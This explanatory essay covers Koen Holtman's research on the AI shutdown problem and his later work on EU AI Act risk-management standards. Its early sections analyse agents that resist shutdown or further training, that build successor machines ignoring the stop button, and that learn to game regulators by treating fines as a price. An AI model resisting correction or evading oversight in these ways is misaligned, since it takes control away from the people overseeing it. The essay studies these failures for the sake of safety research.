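A more damaging objection came from a forum author who had not heard of Holtman's work. In *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* (2024), johnswentworth suggested building an agent from two sub-agents, each with a veto. One plans as if nobody will press the shutdown button, and closely resembles Holtman's 2021 planner. The other plans as if somebody will press it. When a commenter pointed to Holtman's 2019 paper, johnswentworth replied that its approach basically did not work, because the agent acts before the press as if it will keep its old goal forever, and so has no reason to build successors that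 obey the button.

The commenter answered that the simulator shows the opposite. In one run, the agent can build a second assembly line with its own sub-agent, and with g_c in place it chooses a sub-agent that it can stop. So johnswentworth proposed a test in which the agent must choose between two machines at the start. One makes a petrol car in every step forever, and the other does so until the press and then switches to electric cars. The commenter had offered to program such a case, but the thread contains no reply to the proposal.

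Holtman's formulas imply that without g_c, the agent prefers a separate machine that ignores the button to one that obeys it, as johnswentworth said. Any harm the machine does after the press reduces the reward that the agent actually earns under R_S, but it also reduces by the same amount the V(R_S, x) that the correction subtracts. The harm cancels out, leaving only V(R′_N, x). By that measure, the disobedient machine earns 2 points a step after the press and the obedient one earns 1.

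With g_c, the agent chooses the obedient machine in this example, because the other one would bring the penalty in every step. But g_c only checks that the shutdown goal could still earn 5 points. If the agent also keeps its own factory, it could earn 10 points a step from electric cars after the press and lose only 2 to the disobedient machine. The penalty then never applies, so the agent prefers the disobedient machine again. Holtman's simulation avoided this because the second line was as big as the first, so its 10 petrol cars a step would have lost more points than the factory could earn.

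johnswentworth also suspected an error in Holtman's proof that the agent protects its shutdown goal. That proof appears to be sound, but it is about an agent that rewrites the R_S in its own core. Such an agent would really earn less after the press while the correction still subtracted the full amount, so it has reason to leave R_S alone. The argument does not extend to separate machines. Holtman had in effect conceded this in 2021, when he wrote that a sub-agent is unlikely to carry the main agent's safety mechanisms, because adding them would not serve the main agent's goal. He called the general problem of stopping sub-agents in an emergency "still unsolved".

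Another critic thought that Holtman had solved only a narrow problem, in which the designer already knows how to identify the event "someone pressed the button" in the agent's model of the world. Holtman had indeed assumed that the sensors report correctly and excluded the problem of fooled sensors. His terminal and signed messages make the event easier to identify, because the agent's core reads them as digital signals and does not have to recognise a physical button, but they do not help the agent recognise a petrol car.

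Holtman wrote in 2023 that whether corrigibility is solved depends on which kind of corrigibility and which kind of "solved" one means. He said he might agree that it is unsolved for some combinations, and referred readers to the Unstoppable Weasel.

### Later research on shutdown

Some later academic work cites Holtman's 2020 paper among several indifference methods and criticises them all. The criticisms are that an indifferent agent need not preserve equipment used only for shutdown, or make sure that it receives the right instructions. Holtman had anticipated the first criticism with the penalty g_c and, in 2020, with a similar one.

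In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proved three theorems about why the problem is hard. They show that an agent which meets a few harmless-looking conditions will in many cases work to block a press of the button or to bring one about, even if it loses something by this. Holtman relied on such losses to keep his agent away from the button, so his design can work only if the agent breaks at least one of those conditions. Thornley proposed training agents to prefer one course of events to another only when shutdown comes after the same length of time in both. Such an agent is neutral about when it gets shut down, much as Holtman's is neutral about whether the button is pressed, but its neutrality has to come from training and not from a formula that a designer adds. *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, a follow-up on this proposal, credits the statement of the problem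 to the 2015 paper and to Thornley.

Another recent approach replaces the single utility function with five, ranked in strict order. Deference to people and access to the off switch rank above the agent's task. The proofs also cover agents that see only part of their surroundings and agents that copy themselves, the cases where Holtman's work was weakest.

Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, begins with training, as Holtman's first critic did. A system that has only partly learned its intended goal may already have reason to avoid further updates, which would prevent its developers from finishing its training or correcting their mistakes. Hudson proposes constructing goals that lead the system to accept updates. Holtman's 2019 safety layer has a similar form, since he also described it as a transformation of whatever utility function the agent already had.

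## From mathematics to policy and European AI standards, 2021 to 2026

Holtman explained his turn from mathematics to policy in late 2021 more fully in a reply to a forum reader. The reader had noticed that alignment researchers usually picture either an AI that serves a single user, such as the passenger in a self-driving car, or one that must avoid a catastrophe for all 7.8 billion people. Holtman answered that he considered both cases "more solved" than many researchers on the forum liked to believe, and that he was moving to the cases in between, where an AI affects groups of people who want different things. He must have meant solved well enough to move on, since his own papers had left some problems open.

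### Whose values

In *Demanding and Designing Aligned Cognitive Architectures* (2021), Holtman thought that the word "aligned" could have no single, objectively true meaning because it carries a moral judgement. He preferred to let representatives of everyone affected, excluding the AIs themselves, settle the meaning in an informed debate. Their agreement would work as a social contract, and a developer who met its obligations would earn the moral right to call an AI aligned. He added that people soon stop accepting such a contract if nobody updates or enforces it.

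Technical people tend to stay out of this debate, and Holtman traced their reluctance to a common division of labour in information technology. A specification team talks to the people a new system will affect and writes down exactly what it should do. An implementation team then works out how to make a computer do it. Only the specification team has to deal with people who distrust one another and who will judge its work by how it shifts the balance of power between them. Many technologists would rather spend their whole career on implementation. Holtman saw the promise of such a "politics-free career path" in machine-learning research, which treats the reward function as the full specification of what an AI should do and leaves someone else to write it. Researchers build systems that can maximise any reward function and measure their progress with benchmarks.

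He suspected a similar motive behind the enthusiasm for AI systems that learn their reward function from a human teacher, who might press one button on a remote control to approve and another to punish. This reduces the programming work, but he thought many technologists mainly hoped it would let them avoid the difficult conversations.

Holtman based this claim on his own experience of gently pushing technical experts towards the specification side, when the vast majority ignored, countered or deflected him. That is thin support for a claim about a whole profession, and he cited a fair number of researchers who had taken up such questions. He also told the forum reader that people who study fairness in AI discuss "aligned with whom" in quite sophisticated ways. His explanation probably fits the researchers around him, who worried mostly about existential risk, better than it fits the whole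 field.

Holtman thought that pushing machine-learning researchers harder would be unkind and unlikely to achieve enough. He wanted the other participants in the debate to stop expecting these researchers to lead it. He also wanted them to treat many alignment problems as problems of politics and systems engineering, which covers the whole path from specification to implementation, and to know enough about the technology to make demands that designers could already meet.

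An automated compliance officer is one such demand. The AI first lists the actions open to it, for example all the advertisements it could show to a visitor. An expert system, a technique from the 1980s in which programmers write the rules by hand, removes the illegal ones, such as gambling advertisements for minors. Another program scores the rest on expected profit, and the AI picks the highest-scoring one. Holtman warned that a machine-learning researcher, asked for a law-abiding AI, would probably propose a project to turn legal texts into rules automatically. The debate would then stall until the research succeeded, although an old technique could already meet the demand. The example favors his argument, however, because programmers can list advertisements and write rules about them, whereas nobody can list in advance everything an AI might write in free text.

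### Treating a fine as a price

An AI may also learn how the law is enforced and exploit it. Holtman imagined a company that uses a reinforcement learner, a system that learns which actions bring reward, to manage its customers and rewards it for profit. Customers who feel mistreated may complain to a regulator, which may fine the company. The system learns to provide expensive services only to those likely to complain, and so treats the fine as a cost of doing business. If every company used such systems, competition would drive them to game their customers and regulators more and more aggressively, which Holtman thought could destabilise society. In 2021 he believed this would take at least one more major technical breakthrough.

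He discussed several remedies, which can be compared using invented numbers. Suppose a service the company owes its customers costs 30 euros to provide, and withholding it brings a 200-euro fine with probability p. An AI that maximises profit withholds the service whenever 200p < 30, that is, from every customer with less than a 15% chance of causing a fine. The table gives the AI's expected loss in euros from withholding the service. The AI provides the service only if that loss is above 30.

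| What the AI counts as a loss | p = 30% | p = 5% | p = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fine | 60: provides | 10: withholds | 0.2: withholds |
| The fine times 100 | 6,000: provides | 1,000: provides | 20: withholds |
| Nothing, as fines are left out | 0: withholds | 0: withholds | 0: withholds |
| A direct penalty of 50 per mistreated customer | 50: provides | 50: provides | 50: provides |

Holtman saw that multiplying the fine still leaves customers who rarely complain at a disadvantage, and he thought a direct penalty for mistreatment was safer. Leaving the fines out was closest to his earlier research. The AI then plans as if there were no regulator, much as his counterfactual planner acts as if its stop button did not work. He expected this to suppress the unequal treatment of customers. In the example it does, but only because the AI now denies the service to everybody. A designer would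 have to combine it with something that makes the AI provide the service, such as the direct penalty or the compliance officer.

People already demand this kind of selective blindness from one another. A business owner should treat men and women alike even when one group is more profitable, and civil servants must ignore certain facts about citizens. Research on fairness had shown that "ignoring gender" has several plausible technical definitions, some of which encode conflicting moral judgements. Holtman wanted the people affected to choose between them through debate. There was also a technical problem, because a deep neural network spreads what it has learned over many numbers that are hard to interpret, and in 2021 nobody knew how to remove a single fact reliably. Holtman's workaround left the network unchanged and wrapped it in a causal diagram that produces the desired wrong predictions.

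He conceded that such changes make an AI a worse economic actor when judged only by its reward function. He still expected political agreement to be possible, because he believed that most companies would prefer a market that rewards honest dealing. In a later forum comment, Holtman wrote that growth in this kind of research would have to come mostly from "demand pull", meaning laws and regulators that ban certain unaligned uses of AI.

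### How standards support the EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in 2021, and the final text appeared in July 2024. It bans some uses of AI and places duties on the providers of high-risk systems, including systems that serve as safety components of products. The Act states these duties in general terms and leaves much of the detail to technical standards.

On 22 May 2023 the Commission asked two private organisations, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards. Experts in their joint committee, JTC 21, draft the texts. In a presentation of its work, CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 (2024) put risk management first among the topics the Commission had requested. Each draft European standard goes through a public enquiry before adoption, and the Commission then decides whether to endorse the result.

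The legal benefit of following an endorsed standard is a presumption of conformity. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated in October 2026), a high-risk system is presumed to comply with the Act's requirements if it conforms to the corresponding harmonised standard, meaning one that the EU has published in its Official Journal. Providers may choose another method, but they must then show that it satisfies the law.

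Holtman, who had worked on web standards in the 1990s, joined JTC 21 in November 2022 to work on risk management standards, half a year before the Commission's formal request. On his forum profile, he writes that he takes part under the company name Holtman Systems Research. JTC 21's ongoing projects are confidential, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), so his exact tasks are hard to trace.

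The committee's central standard on his subject is prEN 18228 ("prEN" marks a draft European standard). Work on it began on 9 April 2024 in JTC 21's working group on operational aspects, according to the project record *AI Risk Management* from DIN, the German standards body. The 71-page draft reached the enquiry stage on 7 May 2026, almost fifteen months after the due date, according to iTeh's catalogue entry, also titled *AI Risk Management*.

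Under the draft, the provider of an AI system first identifies hazards in the system's intended use and in reasonably foreseeable misuse. It estimates how likely and how severe the resulting harm would be, including violations of fundamental rights as well as damage to health and safety, and compares each risk with criteria for what is acceptable. It then adds controls, checks that they work, and judges the remaining risk, first for each hazard and then for the whole system. After release, the provider continues to collect information and repeats the steps where necessary.

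### When experts cannot agree

A participant in a forum discussion of AI safety standards pointed out that nobody knows how to verify that a sufficiently powerful system is safe, and that experts disagree even about what evidence would be enough. Holtman, by then a member of JTC 21, replied that this is less of an obstacle than it seems, because a committee can always decide not to agree. If a standard requires a certain level of safety and the experts cannot agree on any evidence-based method for verifying that a given system reaches it, the standard will contain no way for that system to comply, although this is usually implicit. If the law requires compliance, the company can never sell the system in the EU or, if it is an online service, let it interact with EU residents.

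On this view, sceptics on a committee only have to remain unpersuaded that there is a way to show a system is safe, and do not have to prove that it is dangerous. Holtman thought the worst systems would be the easiest to handle, because experts quickly agree that they cannot define a test for a technology known to be wildly unpredictable. He granted that borderline cases are complicated, with or without a standard.

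The argument depends on the law requiring compliance with the standard, which the AI Act does not do. Holtman acknowledged this in an aside, saying that a company that cannot comply with the standards has several other options under the Act, though none is a loophole for escaping all expert scrutiny. This last claim is too strong if he meant scrutiny by outsiders. Under Article 43 of the Act as passed in 2024, providers of most listed high-risk systems, such as software for hiring or credit scoring, assess their own systems without needing outside approval before sale, although authorities can intervene later. A missing route in the standard therefore makes selling the system legally riskier, but not illegal.

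Holtman also assumed that the standard itself would define the required level of safety. The draft of prEN 18228 requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but specifies no acceptable levels. Each provider therefore decides what is safe enough, and the committee's experts never have to agree on it. This largely moves the veto that Holtman described from the committee to the provider, although a provider without usable evidence would still have trouble, since the draft also calls for testing and a judgement on the remaining risk. In a white paper on AI standardisation, Galisai (2026) justified a similar approach by pointing to systems that behave partly at random and to immature evaluation methods. Galisai proposed that general standards define the process and the form of the evidence, while separate documents for each sector set the thresholds.

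Events have also gone against Holtman's expectation that the company would have to wait if the experts came to no result. CEN and CENELEC missed the Commission's first deadline of April 2025 and then an extended one in August. In 2026 the EU amended the Act to postpone the duties for high-risk systems, partly because the standards were missing. Disagreement over verification may have had little to do with the delay. Still, when a committee produces no standards, legislators have to choose between enforcing the duties without them and postponing the duties.

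### Private bodies and public choices

Other critics ask whether standards bodies should make such decisions. In a reply to Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, the European Commission (2025) described CEN and CENELEC as bodies under private law. It wrote that it was not responsible for the content they produce and could only review finished drafts and decide whether to endorse them. Hennessy and Mügge, in *European standardization in flux* (2026), describe a more active Commission, which said it had joined working group discussions, especially on fundamental rights. A later issue of ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* reported that the Commission would assess every requested standard before the public enquiry.

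Hennessy and Mügge explain this as a dilemma. The EU needs the standards bodies' technical expertise, but it also wants to keep control because some decisions, such as what counts as automated discrimination, are political. They warn that EU interference could damage the legitimacy of European standardisation.

Corporate Europe Observatory took its objections to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. It complained that CEN and CENELEC did not have to publish the names of the people involved or the minutes of their meetings, and that the Commission had not ensured a balanced mix of interests, according to CADE's *EU Ombudswoman investigates transparency in AI standards process*. The Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, found no maladministration in her decision of 25 November 2026, but two days later her office announced in *Commission asked to enhance transparency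 around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) that she had asked the Commission for improvements.

These complaints are serious by the standard Holtman set in 2021. He wanted representatives of all affected people to agree on what "aligned" means, and he valued the debate partly because it would give the result legitimacy. Outsiders can hardly judge whether a confidential committee meets that condition. The public enquiry and efforts like the trade unions' newsletter help, but both depend on people who have the time and knowledge to comment on a long technical draft.

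### The AI Standards Lab

On 22 December 2023 Holtman posted a notice of research analyst openings at the AI Standards Lab, which prepares material for the people who write AI standards. He was doing policy work almost full-time by then. He appears from the notice to have helped run the lab, but his formal position there is unclear.

Holtman co-wrote the lab's catalogue of risks, *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024). It covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks, and systems built from them. Holtman is one of six authors and lists both the lab and Holtman Systems Research as affiliations. The four authors after the first two appear in random order, so his place at the end of the list doesn't indicate how much he contributed.

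The catalogue takes up more than 40 pages in seven chapters, which range from model development and evaluation to cybersecurity and the effects of AI on society. Each item is either a source of risk or a measure for managing risk. The items come from existing literature but have been reworded, and the catalogue is in the public domain so that a committee can paste the text into a standard without permission or attribution. It describes each measure but not when to use it, which is for the standard's writers to decide. Measures still at the research stage are labelled "experimental".

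An engineer can also use the catalogue as a checklist, to lower the chance of overlooking a risk. The authors did not consider it exhaustive and did not rank the risks. One chapter covers AI agents, with sections on goal-directedness, deception and self-proliferation. Holtman had met such concerns in AGI research, and they now appeared in a reference work for safety engineers, alongside entries on bias and privacy.

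Gipiškis and colleagues also thought that the hardest step in safety engineering for general-purpose AI is deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable, because that judgement is partly moral. They wrote that under the AI Act neither engineers nor their managers should make the moral part alone, and that it should involve an investigation into what society as a whole finds acceptable. In older fields, engineers can often look up a threshold in an approved standard. Gipiškis and colleagues did not expect this to be possible for general-purpose AI, but thought standards writers could supply tools and processes to make the judgement easier. The later draft standard prEN 18228 provides a process for setting the criteria for acceptable risk, and an annex on fundamental rights, but providers still set the criteria.

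As of October 2026, there was no harmonised standard for general-purpose models that could use the catalogue, because the Commission had not requested any standards for these models. It referred their providers instead to a code of practice, which does not give them a presumption of conformity. The catalogue was also written for such codes, and some of its items apply to narrower systems too.

### The position in December 2026

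The first harmonised standard under the Act, on quality management for providers of AI systems, came out in October 2026. The risk management standard was still a draft. According to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), Germany's public enquiry on the draft closed on 11 November, and publication was planned for 30 March 2027. That would leave providers about eight months before the postponed duties begin to apply to the high-risk uses listed in the Act on 2 December 2027. The duties begin on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU laws already regulate.

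The latest dated public work under Holtman's name appears to be the catalogue of October 2024. His undated forum profile describes his standards work in the present tense. JTC 21 publishes its drafts under the committee's name, so he may well have kept working on them after October 2024.
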